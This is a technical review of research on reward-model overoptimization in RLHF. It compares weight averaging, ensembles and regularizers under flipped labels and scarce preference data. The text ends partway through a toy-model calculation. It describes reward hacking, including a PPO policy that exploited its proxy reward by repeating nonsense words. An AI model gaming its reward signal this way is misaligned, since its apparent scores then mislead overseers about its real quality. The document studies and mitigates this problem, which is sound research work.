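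The baseline was the single reward model with the highest accuracy on the test pairs, which is stricter than the baseline Coste and colleagues used, the average ensemble member. Averaging the weights of six models beat this baseline in every setting. With eight candidate summaries per post from a PaLM writer, the largest gain in control score was about 0.14 points with clean labels and about 0.25 with flipped labels. With up to 1,000 candidates from another language model, T5, the largest gains were about 0.35 with clean labels and 0.6 with flipped labels.

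These gains are in points, not percentages, so by this measure weight averaging helped more when labels were flipped. But it did not make up for the flipped labels, since the best control score with the PaLM writer still fell from about 5.8 to about 5.

In a third experiment, reported in an appendix, Ramé and colleagues had the control model label the training pairs itself, as in Gao and colleagues' synthetic setup. Because the control model is also the grader, these labels matched the grader exactly. In contrast, the control model agreed with PaLM-L's "clean" labels on only 80.1% of the test pairs, so about a fifth of those labels were wrong by the grader's standard before anyone flipped them. If training pairs are similar, randomly flipping a quarter of the labels would raise the disagreement to about 35%.

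| Training labels | Disagreement with the grader | Largest gain with T5 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| From the control model | 0% | about 0.13 |
| From PaLM-L | about 20% | about 0.35 |
| From PaLM-L, a quarter flipped | about 35% | about 0.6 |

The gain grows with each increase in disagreement and is more than four times as large in the last row as in the first. An experimenter who used the last setting to represent labels like those in the first would greatly overstate the gain. But each row uses only one set of reward models, and the measured gain also depends partly on luck in the choice of baseline. On clean labels, the reward model that ranked second on the test pairs beat the top-ranked one at choosing T5 summaries. Ramé and colleagues also warn that labels from the control model changed how much the runs differed from one another, which could account for part of the small gain in the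 first row.

PaLM-L's pairwise judgments agree with the control scores. The weakest alternative's lowest win rate against the six-model average was about 38% with clean labels and about 30% with flipped labels.

### Reinforcement learning and the 79.4% win rate

For reinforcement learning, Ramé and colleagues used a simpler algorithm than PPO, again with a KL penalty. WARM reached higher control scores than the single reward models on both clean and flipped labels, and its scores took longer to collapse. But these results can't show whether flips increased the gain, because the penalty coefficient was 0.003 in the main clean runs and 0.01 in the runs with flips. The clean runs reached a KL distance of about 1,000 from the starting model, while those with flips reached only about 175. As with Coste and colleagues' ensembles, a stronger penalty leaves less damage for WARM to prevent.

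They also trained on clean labels with the coefficient at 0.01, which allows a fairer comparison of the scores. The best control score was then about 10, compared with about 7 with flips, so a difference in penalty does not explain why the runs with flips scored lower.

The leading result in the published abstract, a 79.4% win rate, comes from the clean runs, so injected label flips cannot have inflated it. PaLM-L compared summaries from two language models, one trained for 3,500 steps against an average of six reward models and the other for 3,000 steps against the best single reward model. The win rate is how often it preferred the first model's summaries. This large advantage is evidence against the suspicion that weight averaging helps only when labels have been artificially corrupted.

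The 79.4% figure also reflects PaLM-L's preferences, including any that people do not share, because PaLM-L both supplied the training labels and judged the results. Ramé and colleagues chose this labeler because earlier work had found that it agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. That makes it a reasonable substitute, but 79.4% is still not a human preference rate. The researchers also trained both language models with a penalty coefficient of 0.003, although they found that WARM works best with a weaker penalty than a single reward model does. A separately tuned baseline might have lost by less.

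Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were the least accurate of the ten.

### Do prediction ensembles memorize the flips?

Ramé and colleagues concluded that prediction ensembles memorize corrupted labels and do not make reward models more robust to them. This seems to contradict the results of Coste and colleagues, whose prediction ensembles had a larger advantage over single models when a quarter of the labels were flipped.

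Both findings can be true because they concern different responses. Ramé and colleagues measured memorization on the flipped training pairs. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning use the reward model's scores for new responses, so a memorized error matters only if it distorts those scores. If most members of an ensemble have memorized a flipped pair, the ensemble will also get that pair wrong. But the resulting distortions in the scores of new responses can still differ between members, and averaging the scores then cancels part of them.

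In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this in image classifiers. During training, predictions on mislabeled images changed class about twice as often as predictions on correctly labeled ones, which suggests that wrong labels have an unstable effect on what a network learns. In a small demonstration, they flipped 20% of the labels at random and trained 16 networks. Each network's decision boundary bent sharply around the flipped examples, but the ensemble's boundary was much smoother. The effects of the flips cancel more easily in this demonstration than they would in reward models, because each network saw only a random half of the data and so missed about half of the flips.

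Their larger experiments also show that a prediction ensemble helps more when more labels are wrong. They trained eight networks on a standard set of small images, averaged the weights within each run, and then averaged the eight networks' predictions. On clean labels, the error rate fell from 9.8% for a single network to 8.2%. With labels from individual human annotators, about 17% of them wrong, it fell from 28.6% to 23.5%, so the gain rose from 1.5 points to 5.1. The ensemble reached 23.5% after longer training than was best for a single network, whose error had by then risen to 31.6%. Compared with that overtrained network, the gain would be 8.1 points, but a developer could get three of those points by stopping the single network's training earlier.

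The two reward-model studies also tested different ensembles. Ramé and colleagues averaged the scores of only two models, to save computation. They did not try the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rules, which were more robust to flipped labels than the plain average in Coste and colleagues' five-model ensembles. WARM's lead over a two-model average therefore does not show that it would beat a five-model ensemble using one of those rules.

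## Do regularizers and ensembles help more when preference data are scarce?

Regularizers and ensembles sometimes help more when preference data are scarce, but not reliably. A regularizer called GRM added more accuracy with 40,000 preference pairs than with 400,000 in most of its developers' tests. When another team ran the comparison on a newer language model, GRM usually added more with 400,000. The gain from a three-model ensemble was also inconsistent in the GRM developers' tests, shrinking with scarce data on one benchmark and growing on another.

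### What more pairs do for an ordinary reward model

Gao and colleagues varied the number of gold-labelled pairs while holding the proxy at 12 million parameters. More pairs raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization in both best-of-n sampling and PPO. The coefficients α and β changed less regularly with the number of pairs than with proxy size, so we can't derive a simple formula for the effect of extra data from these results.

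For best-of-n, they also tried every combination of proxy size and dataset size. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance, and the gold scores after optimization reflected this. Larger proxies did not need much less data than small ones to pass this threshold, although the team's other internal results contradicted this. Four passes over a dataset gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many pairs did substantially better.

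When there are too few preference pairs to learn from, reward models guess at random, and averaging them produces another random guess, so an ensemble's gain must start near zero. The gain can grow once the models have learned something, and it may shrink again when plentiful data leave few errors to correct. Two experimenters could therefore report opposite trends because they tested different dataset sizes.

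Where the range begins depends on the setup. Aouad and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to datasets of 600 pairs and up. The curve explained 99% of the variation for their smallest proxy, so a long flat stretch below 2,000 pairs is unlikely. Their proxies came from newer language models, and they drew 300 pairs from each prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts. Datasets of this size are still in use. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) collected simulated preferences on only 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions in each round of training.

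### How GRM works

The scoring layer that turns a pretrained language model into a reward model starts with random weights. Early in training, it can distort the features the rest of the network learned from text, and a small preference dataset may not be enough to repair them.

Yang and colleagues designed the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) to prevent this. It keeps the layer that predicts the next word, which developers usually remove, next to the scoring layer. Both read the same hidden states, the network's internal representation of the prompt and response. Training minimizes

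L = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text,

where L_reward is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and α is normally 0.01. In the version that the team recommends, named SFT after supervised fine-tuning,

L_text = −log σ(β log π(y₁ | x)), with β = 0.1.

Here π(y₁ | x) is the probability that the word-predicting layer gives to the preferred response. When this probability is very small, as it is for a long response, L_text is almost exactly −β log π(y₁ | x), so the term mainly trains the model to write the preferred responses. If the log-probability of a response is −200, L_text is about 20 and adds 0.2 to the total loss. A pair on which the reward model is undecided adds about 0.69, so the regularizer has a modest but steady influence.

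Two other versions use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the word-predicting layer to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. One compares the probabilities with those of the original language model, and the other leaves out the original model to save memory.

These terms come from an adversarial problem in which the reward model minimizes its own loss plus a multiple of the highest KL-penalized reward that any policy could obtain from it. The best policy for a given reward model has a known formula, and substituting it leaves the reward loss plus a DPO term and an SFT term. In the derivation, that formula ties the policy to the reward model exactly, but in GRM the two layers only share hidden states. The argument therefore motivates the regularizer but does not prove that GRM resists optimization.

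### Accuracy with 400,000 and 40,000 pairs

Yang and colleagues trained reward models on subsets of Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets, without flipping any labels. They tested the models on 8,000 held-out pairs from the same collection and on two outside benchmarks. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot answers. The table covers reward models built on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2B. The top row gives an ordinary reward model's accuracy in percent, and the other rows give each method's gain in percentage points. These are gains in accuracy on fixed pairs, not in gold score after optimization.

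| Method | Held-out, 400K | Held-out, 40K | HHH, 400K | HHH, 40K | MT-Bench, 400K | MT-Bench, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 72.1 | 68.8 | 73.4 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 69.1 |
| GRM (SFT) | +1.1 | +2.7 | +6.4 | +8.4 | +2.2 | +3.9 |
| GRM (DPO, no original model) | +1.8 | +2.6 | +6.3 | +6.3 | +1.8 | +3.0 |
| GRM (DPO) | +1.7 | +1.4 | +5.8 | +1.3 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Average of three reward models | +0.7 | +1.1 | +3.4 | +1.9 | +2.5 | +2.0 |
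| Margin loss | −0.1 | +0.8 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| Label smoothing | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −1.5 | 0.0 | +2.8 |

The SFT version of GRM improved more on the ordinary reward model when data were scarce, and this held on all three tests. Trained on 40,000 pairs, it beat the ordinary model trained on 400,000 on both outside benchmarks and came within 0.6 points of it on the held-out pairs. On those held-out pairs, GRM removed about 4% of the ordinary model's errors when both were trained on 400,000 pairs and about 9% when both were trained on 40,000, so the larger gain does not arise simply because a weaker model has more errors to fix.

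GRM's gains on both outside benchmarks were smaller with 8,000 pairs than with 40,000, so the trend did not continue. With 8,000 pairs, GRM gained 2.9 points on the held-out pairs, 6.8 on HHH-Alignment and 2.1 on MT-Bench. The 8,000-pair runs give some support to the idea that training damages features. On HHH-Alignment, a reward model whose pretrained network stayed frozen scored 68.8%, while the ordinary model, whose whole network was trained, scored 65.1%. With 400,000 pairs, the ordinary model was ahead by 7 points. On MT-Bench, though, the two were practically tied with 8,000 pairs.

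The three-model ensemble's gain shrank on both outside benchmarks when preference data were scarce. On HHH-Alignment, it fell from 3.4 points to 1.9. With less data, the ensemble's members might share more errors, which averaging cannot remove, although the team did not measure this. The drop could also be chance, since HHH-Alignment has only 221 comparisons and 1.5 points is about three of them. The 8,000 held-out pairs are a more precise test, with a sampling error of about 0.5 points for each accuracy, and on them the ensemble's gain rose slightly with less data.

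Whether the regularizer helps more when data are scarce depends on its settings. The DPO version's gain on HHH-Alignment fell from 5.8 points to 1.3 when the data became scarce. Yang and colleagues also tried the plain text-prediction loss, −log π(y₁ | x), at two strengths. With α = 0.001, the gain on HHH-Alignment grew from 6.8 points to 10.4 as the data shrank, but with α = 0.005 it fell from 4.2 to 2.1. A developer who tried only the stronger setting would conclude that scarcity makes the regularizer less useful on that benchmark.

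The text used to train GRM's word-predicting layer also matters when preference data are scarce. Replacing the preferred responses with general pretraining text, such as web pages and books, worked about as well as the standard method with 400,000 preference pairs. With 40,000, it scored 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 78.7% for the standard method. Some of GRM's advantage on small datasets therefore comes from extracting more information from each preference pair, not only from preserving what the model had already learned.

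### Label smoothing and margin loss

Label smoothing and margin loss change only the reward loss, so they cost almost nothing to try. Write Δ for the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Label smoothing in its usual form minimizes

−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ),

which treats each label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. With ε = 0.1, the setting here, the loss is lowest when the model gives the preferred response a 90% chance of winning, or a lead of 2.2 points. A larger lead raises the loss again, which discourages the model from becoming very confident about any label.

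Margin loss replaces Δ with Δ − m, where m grows with the gap between the two responses' quality scores in the dataset. The model must then separate a pair more widely when one response is clearly better.

Neither label smoothing nor margin loss improved accuracy consistently, and neither method's effect showed a clear relationship with the amount of data. Label smoothing did not change accuracy on MT-Bench with 400,000 pairs and raised it by 2.8 points with 40,000, but it lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment at both sizes. Margin loss raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment with the large dataset and lowered it slightly with the small one.

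### Larger reward models

Yang and colleagues also tested a second base model, Mistral 7B, on RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Again, the top row shows accuracy and the other rows show gains.

| Method | Gemma 2B, 400K | Gemma 2B, 40K | Mistral 7B, 400K | Mistral 7B, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 68.2 | 64.5 | 76.3 | 68.2 |
| GRM (SFT) | +2.6 | +2.3 | +1.3 | +10.2 |
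| GRM (SFT), simpler scoring layer | +3.3 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +10.1 |
| Average of three reward models | +2.8 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| Margin loss | +2.0 | +1.6 | −1.8 | −5.4 |
| Label smoothing | +2.4 | −3.4 | 0.0 | +3.9 |

GRM's gain with Mistral rises from 1.3 points to 10.2, which is the strongest evidence that it helps more when data are scarce. About half of the larger gain comes from reasoning questions, where the ordinary reward model fell from 69.5% to 57.9% with less data while GRM rose from 71.2% to 78.6%. GRM's overall score was also slightly higher with 40,000 pairs than with 400,000, which is odd given that it had a tenth of the data. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to one unlucky baseline run.

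GRM still produced gains with 400,000 pairs, though smaller ones, and it also performed well with more data and a larger model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, fully fine-tuned with GRM on about 700,000 pairs, scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an existing reward model with the same base and training data. A different group trained the existing model, so differences in training settings may account for part of the 2.3-point gap.

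### A newer base model reverses the trend

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* compared the same dataset sizes on Gemma 2 2B, the successor to Gemma 2B. Its own method, BNRM, represents each response as a list of non-negative feature values, most of them close to zero, and computes the reward as their weighted sum. BNRM learns probability distributions for the feature values and the weights, and its training loss penalizes distributions that stray far from a prior, which is a distribution chosen before seeing any data. This is meant to switch off features that predict preferences only by accident.

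The table gives gains over an ordinary reward model on Gemma 2 2B, in percentage points.

| Test | GRM (SFT), 400K | GRM (SFT), 40K | Ensemble, 400K | Ensemble, 40K | BNRM, 400K | BNRM, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | +2.3 | +1.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.2 | +2.7 |
| HHH-Alignment | +1.8 | +1.3 | −2.5 | +0.7 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| MT-Bench | +2.3 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +3.5 |
| RewardBench | +0.2 | +1.6 | +0.7 | +2.1 | +2.0 | +4.0 |

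GRM now gained more with the larger dataset on the first three tests, where the trend had been the opposite with Gemma 2B. It still gained more with the smaller dataset on RewardBench. The ensemble's trend on HHH-Alignment also reversed. The ensemble helped slightly with 40,000 pairs, but with 400,000 it was 2.5 points worse than a single reward model.

Changing the base model mattered more than changing the amount of data. With 40,000 pairs, GRM's gain on HHH-Alignment was 8.4 points on Gemma 2B and 1.3 points on Gemma 2 2B. An ordinary reward model built on Gemma 2 2B with 40,000 pairs reached 74.5% accuracy on the held-out pairs, higher than one built on Gemma 2B with 400,000, so whether 40,000 pairs is a small dataset depends on how much the base model has already learned.

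BNRM gives the most consistent evidence that gains are larger when preference data are scarce. On both base models and all four tests, it helped more with 40,000 pairs than with 400,000, though the differences were mostly modest. In separate runs on Gemma 2B with 1,000 to 20,000 pairs, its advantage over an ordinary reward model grew as the data shrank. On RewardBench, BNRM with 1,000 pairs matched the ordinary model with 20,000. One would expect this pattern from a prior, which has the most influence when there are few data.

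The gain was much smaller when BNRM started from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was already strong. Further training on the high-quality Skywork preference dataset raised that model's RewardBench score from 93.1% to 93.6%.

*RewardUQ* (2026) gives similar evidence. It compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles and a Bayesian scoring layer, on datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. It ranked them by a score that rewarded confident correct predictions and penalized confident wrong ones. The reward model's size and initialization had the largest effect. The Bayesian layer ranked first in most settings, but an ensemble of small scoring networks beat it on the smallest dataset. However, each dataset came from a different source, so dataset size may not be the reason.

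Some models in that comparison started from reward models that had already learned from around 26 million preference pairs. This especially helped the methods that train only new scoring layers on a fixed network. Counting that earlier training, a developer who adds 62,000 pairs to such a model is not short of preference data.

### Optimizing against GRM, with and without flips

Yang and colleagues tested GRM under optimization by training proxies on 20,000 pairs labelled by a gold model and measuring gold scores on 1,000 other prompts. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. Their larger proxy also started from Mistral 7B, so its errors had to come from the limited data or from how the team trained it, not from being too small to imitate the gold model.

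In best-of-n sampling with clean labels and up to 405 responses, the 7-billion-parameter GRM proxy reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for the ordinary proxy. Ensembles also helped, particularly when they used the lowest of their three members' scores, but less than GRM did. Label smoothing did worse than the other baselines. With Mistral proxies, the gold score fell rapidly as the proxy score rose.

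Under PPO, the baselines' gold scores began to fall early in training, while GRM's kept rising with its proxy score. The team used no KL penalty, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage GRM would have in a tuned pipeline. In one example about flying a kite, the policy trained against the lowest of three scores repeated nonsense words endlessly, while the policy trained against their average gave sensible advice. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, had found the lowest-score rule more robust than the average.

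GPT-4o, which was not used to label the data, also compared the post-PPO policies on 100 prompts. With the 2-billion-parameter proxies, the GRM policy won 68% of comparisons against the policy trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 27%. With the 7-billion-parameter proxies, it won 73% and lost 21%. The benefit therefore does not depend only on the gold model's scores.

The team then flipped 25% of the labels at random in the same 20,000 pairs and repeated the runs. Most methods overoptimized more severely than on clean labels, but GRM still reached a peak gold score above 1.0 and did not decline significantly afterwards. The gap at the end of training therefore probably widened, as it did for the ensembles in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n runs. The size of the increase is uncertain because the flips may also have lowered GRM's own score, and the team plotted the gold scores but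 did not list them in a table.

These runs compare clean and flipped labels at one dataset size, so they cannot show whether flips would matter as much with 400,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that random flips may not resemble real annotation errors, but they could not afford to collect human labels.

The BNRM paper varied dataset size and label noise separately. Besides the runs with fewer pairs, it reported runs that kept the dataset at 40,000 pairs and raised the share of flipped labels from 10% to 40%. At 40%, BNRM improved on an ordinary reward model by up to 16.7% and was about as accurate as an ordinary model trained with 10% to 20% of labels flipped. These runs measured only accuracy, and the paper did not test very small datasets with flipped labels.

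### Scarcity and flips together

Coste and colleagues came closest to separating the effects of scarcity and label noise under optimization. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on different numbers of pairs, up to 46,000, and compared final gold scores for single models and ensembles. In the main sweep they flipped 25% of the labels at every size, so that sweep alone cannot separate the two effects. But they repeated it without flips in an appendix, so the study covers small and large datasets with and without flipped labels.

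With flipped labels, they found that ensembling improved the gold score on top of the improvement from more data. An ensemble therefore does more than substitute for a larger dataset, at least up to 46,000 pairs. This does not show whether ensembling helped more with fewer pairs. Both sweeps are reported as bar charts without numerical values, and the largest dataset is about a ninth the size of the larger one Yang and colleagues used.

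The amount of optimization also complicates the comparison. Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n with n = 12,500 at every dataset size. In a simplified mathematical model, Aouad and colleagues showed that the optimal KL distance grows with the logarithm of the number of preference pairs. For best-of-n, KL distance is roughly log n − 1, so a developer with a tenth of the pairs should draw about a tenth as many responses. Keeping n at 12,500 while cutting the dataset from 46,000 pairs to 4,600 therefore makes n about ten times larger relative to its optimal value. A method that limits overoptimization would then look better on the small dataset, even if its advantage at a suitable n were the same.

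## Why would random flips and small samples make these methods look better?

Random flips and small samples both make a reward model's errors depend more on chance, and ensembles, weight averaging and regularizers are best at reducing that kind of error. Both conditions can also make a single reward model easier to exploit, so a baseline that always draws 12,500 responses falls further behind these methods. But an ensemble doesn't reduce errors that all its members share, and flips probably add some of those too.

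### The signal left in a flipped label

Suppose a judge prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability p, and an experimenter then swaps each label with probability ε. The final label favors y₁ if the judge did and no swap followed, or if the judge did not and a swap followed, so its probability is

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which rearranges to p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

As long as the flip rate ε is below ½, p′ lies on the same side of ½ as p, so the correct ranking stays the same. But flipping labels multiplies the distance from ½ by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.5 at a 25% flip rate and 0.3 at 35%.

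With unlimited data, a flexible enough reward model would still learn the correct ranking despite uniform flips. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that a correct ranking is enough for KL-penalized training to improve on the starting model, even if the reward differences are the wrong size. Uniform flips are therefore harmful mainly because real datasets are limited.

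Halving a lead quadruples the data needed to detect it. For example, it takes about four times as many tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from a fair one as it does for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. By the same rule, flips multiply the number of pairs needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)². The last column applies this to the 46,000 pairs that Coste and colleagues used.

| Flip rate | Signal left | Pairs needed | Clean pairs equivalent to 46,000 |
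|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 29,000 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 times | 11,500 |
| 35% | 0.3 | 11 times | 4,100 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 1,800 |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a training loss that corrects for a known flip rate. The factor is a rule of thumb because it compares two upper bounds on the data needed, and the paper's clean labels already contain Bradley-Terry randomness. A gold model that always prefers the higher-scoring response produces labels without that randomness, so flips may increase the data needed by more than this factor. Such a label carries at most one bit of information, and flipping a quarter of the labels reduces that maximum to 0.19 bits, a factor of about five instead of four.

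How much harm the lost signal does depends on how many pairs remain and how hard they are to tell apart. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied methods such as DPO in a simplified setting where the two kinds of example form two clusters of features. They proved that the error on new pairs stays near zero as long as

ε ≤ ½ − C · √(log N / N),

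where N is the number of pairs and C is larger when each cluster is more spread out. Rearranged, the condition says that N / log N must exceed 4C²/(1 − 2ε)², so the factor from the table appears again. A 25% flip rate could therefore be almost harmless in a large, easy dataset and damaging in a small, difficult one. An experiment that combines flips with few pairs is more likely to fall on the wrong side of this limit than one that uses either alone.

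The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. In a theoretical construction by Aouad and colleagues, 46,000 comparisons would cover only 303 responses, each compared with all the others. Each response's share of wins would then average over 302 labels, so the noise would largely cancel. Coste and colleagues' dataset spread the same number of comparisons over 92,000 responses, so each response appeared in only one pair. If the experimenter flipped that pair's label, the reward model could learn the correct preference only from similar responses.

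### Flips compress the scores

Flips also change the size of the score differences that fit the labels best. Write Δ for the better response's score minus the worse one's. If the gold model labels deterministically and the experimenter then flips a fraction ε, the average loss for a pair is the label-smoothing loss from the GRM comparison:

−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

This is lowest when σ(Δ) = 1 − ε, that is, when

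Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε).

At a 25% flip rate, the difference Δ that minimizes the expected loss is log 3, or about 1.1. It is the same for every pair, whether the gold model's scores for the two responses are nearly equal or far apart. With no flips, a larger Δ always lowers the loss, so Δ keeps growing until training stops.

No reward model can reach this target on all pairs at once. If response A leads B by 1.1 and B leads C by 1.1, then A leads C by 2.2, but the target for that pair is also 1.1. Training has to compromise between the pairs, and the scores are still compressed. With a 25% flip rate and comparisons among many responses, even the best response wins only about 75% of its labeled comparisons, and training gives it a score that predicts this win rate.

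If the judge's choices are themselves random, as in the Bradley-Terry model, flips shrink large reward differences proportionally more than small ones. At a 25% flip rate, a true difference of 1 becomes 0.47, a difference of 2 becomes 0.80, and a difference of 4 becomes 1.05. A reward model trained on such labels learns only a small gap between an excellent response and a good one, so an error of a given size can more easily make it rank the wrong response first.

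Flips thus have the same average effect on the loss as label smoothing. But smoothing treats every pair alike, while flips give some pairs the wrong label and leave the rest intact. A reward model can memorize the mislabeled pairs, and which pairs those are depends on the random draw. The damage flips do beyond the effect of smoothing therefore comes from this added variance.

Compressed scores also affect reinforcement learning, where they may make an inflated gain less likely. If the differences between rewards halve and the developer does not rescale them, the same KL penalty has twice the relative weight and restrains the baseline more. Training may also slow down. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with Pythia and Llama models, training gained reward more slowly when a reward model's scores varied little across responses. Within a fixed training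 budget, a more accurate reward model could therefore produce a worse language model than a less accurate one. Low variation should hinder an ensemble at least as much as its members, because averaging their scores removes some of the remaining variation.

For one type of method, the gain depends on flips by construction. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss L(Δ) with

[(1 − ε)L(Δ) − εL(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε),

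where Δ is now the labeled winner's score minus the other's. Averaged over the flips, this equals the loss on clean labels, so it undoes the compression. In one experiment, they flipped 40% of 10,000 pairs of film reviews, trained reward models, and used PPO to make GPT-2 write positive reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the gold model. The average gold score was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the corrected loss, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary loss on clean labels.

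When ε is zero, the corrected loss is identical to the ordinary one, so its gain is zero. Label smoothing raised the score by 0.09 here but did not help consistently in the GRM comparison, which was run without injected label flips. Ensembles, by contrast, also helped on clean labels.

### Separate errors and shared errors

How much more an ensemble helps with flipped labels depends on which errors the flips add. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, worked this out for a simple neural network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. They divided the expected squared error into bias, which remains after averaging over every source of randomness, and variance, which comes from the initial weights, the choice of training examples, the noise in the labels, and combinations of these. Averaging the predictions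 of k networks trained on the same noisy data from different initial weights affects these parts as follows.

| Source of error | After averaging k networks |
|---|---|
| Bias | unchanged |
| Choice of examples | unchanged |
| Examples and label noise together | unchanged |
| Initial weights | divided by k |
| Initial weights and examples together | divided by k |
| Initial weights, examples and label noise together | divided by k |

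Label noise appears in two rows, one for error that averaging doesn't affect and one for error that it reduces. Both terms grow in proportion to the variance of the noise, so in this model noisier labels always increase both the error that the ensemble removes and the error that remains. This result is for regression with noise added to numerical labels, so it applies to flipped preferences only by analogy.

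The split between the two noise terms depends on network size. The removable term becomes very large near the interpolation threshold, where a network has just enough parameters to fit every training label. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) analyzes a similar model and concludes that, past this threshold, ensembles help only by reducing the variance from label noise and initial weights. Reward models have far more parameters than training pairs, but developers start from pretrained weights and stop training after a few passes over the data, so these theoretical models cannot predict the split for reward models.

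Measurements on deep networks confirm that label noise can increase the effect of variance on test error. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) found that bias was usually larger than variance in image classifiers. With label noise added, the variance was large enough to make the test error rise and then fall as the networks grew. However, the paper compared networks trained on different data, so its variance includes errors that an ensemble trained on one dataset would share.

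A toy model shows how much the split between shared and separate error matters for best-of-n sampling. Suppose the true reward has variance 1 across responses. Each ensemble member's score is the true reward plus an error with variance B that all members share and a separate error with variance V that depends on the member's random seed. The true reward and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The average score of k members then has variance 1 + B + V/k.

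Let aₙ be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 3.9 for n = 12,500. The response that best-of-n selects has an expected average score of aₙ√(1 + B + V/k), and only a fraction 1/(1 + B + V/k) of that is true reward. Its expected gold score is therefore

G = aₙ / √(1 + B + V/k).

The table gives G as a multiple of aₙ, the score a perfect reward model would reach. The values of B and V are invented.

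| Errors | B | V | One model | Five models | Gain | Independent models' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 6% | 1.4 |
| Noise adds separate error | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 29% | 2.5 |
| Noise adds shared error | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 3.5% | 1.1 |
| Noise adds equal amounts of both | 1.125 | 0.875 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 14% | 1.5 |

The last column uses Afrin and Shihab's formula, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two members' errors, which equals B/(B + V) here. With clean labels, five reward models reduce error only as much as 1.4 independent ones would.

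A single model has the same total error and the same gold score in all three noisy rows. But the ensemble's gain ranges from 3.5% to 29%, so the baseline's score alone isn't enough to predict how much an ensemble will help. Measured in points, the ensemble's gain is about three and a half times the clean gain when the noise adds only separate error, 1.7 times when it adds both kinds equally, and less than half the clean gain when it adds only shared error. An experimenter who injects noise that mostly adds separate error will overstate how much an ensemble would help a developer whose annotators mostly add shared error.

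Coste and colleagues' experiment probably falls between the extremes, since the flips increased disagreement among the members even though they had all learned from the same wrong labels. If the flips also compressed the scores, the members' separate errors grew even more relative to the signal than the raw disagreement suggests. An experimenter could estimate the shared error by flipping a different random quarter of the labels for each member. If the ensemble then did much better, the members had shared many of the errors the flips caused.

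Scarce data can also raise both kinds of error. With fewer pairs, the random seed has more influence on what each model learns. The seed has some influence even when little else differs. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten scoring layers to one 2-billion-parameter network and trained them on the same data, and the layers scored identical responses differently. But a small dataset can also cause a shared error. If it happens to contain no bad long answers, every member can learn that long answers are good. These opposing effects may explain why the three-model ensemble's gain shrank with less data on some benchmarks and grew on others.

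A regularizer changes what each reward model learns, so it can reduce shared error as well as separate error. If it halves both in the toy model, a single model's gold score rises by 13% on clean labels and by 22% in every noisy row, regardless of how the noise is split between shared and separate error. This could explain why BNRM benefited more consistently from scarce data than the ensembles did. The calculation leaves out the bias that a real regularizer adds.

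Weight averaging should behave much like an ensemble here, though it may remove somewhat more of the error specific to each model, given Ramé and colleagues' argument about rarely learned features.

### Baselines pushed past their peak

In the toy model, the gold score G keeps rising with n, because the same fraction of the winner's score is true reward however many responses best-of-n draws. The toy model can therefore explain why an ensemble ranks responses better, but not why best-of-n overoptimizes a single reward model. The gold score declines only if rare, large errors dominate the top of the ranking.

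A second toy model adds such errors. Suppose a reward model scores responses perfectly, except that it greatly overrates a few of average quality. If one of these appears among the n draws, it wins, and the gold score is zero. If the reward model overrates a fraction q of responses, the expected gold score is about aₙ(1 − q)ⁿ, which rises at first and then falls toward zero as n grows. The developer can avoid this problem by using the lowest score from five reward models that overrate different responses. Averaging the scores would leave a fifth of each overrating, which might still be enough for an overrated response to win.

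Assume that flips make overrated responses ten times as common. The gains below are in points, with the ensemble always at n = 12,500.

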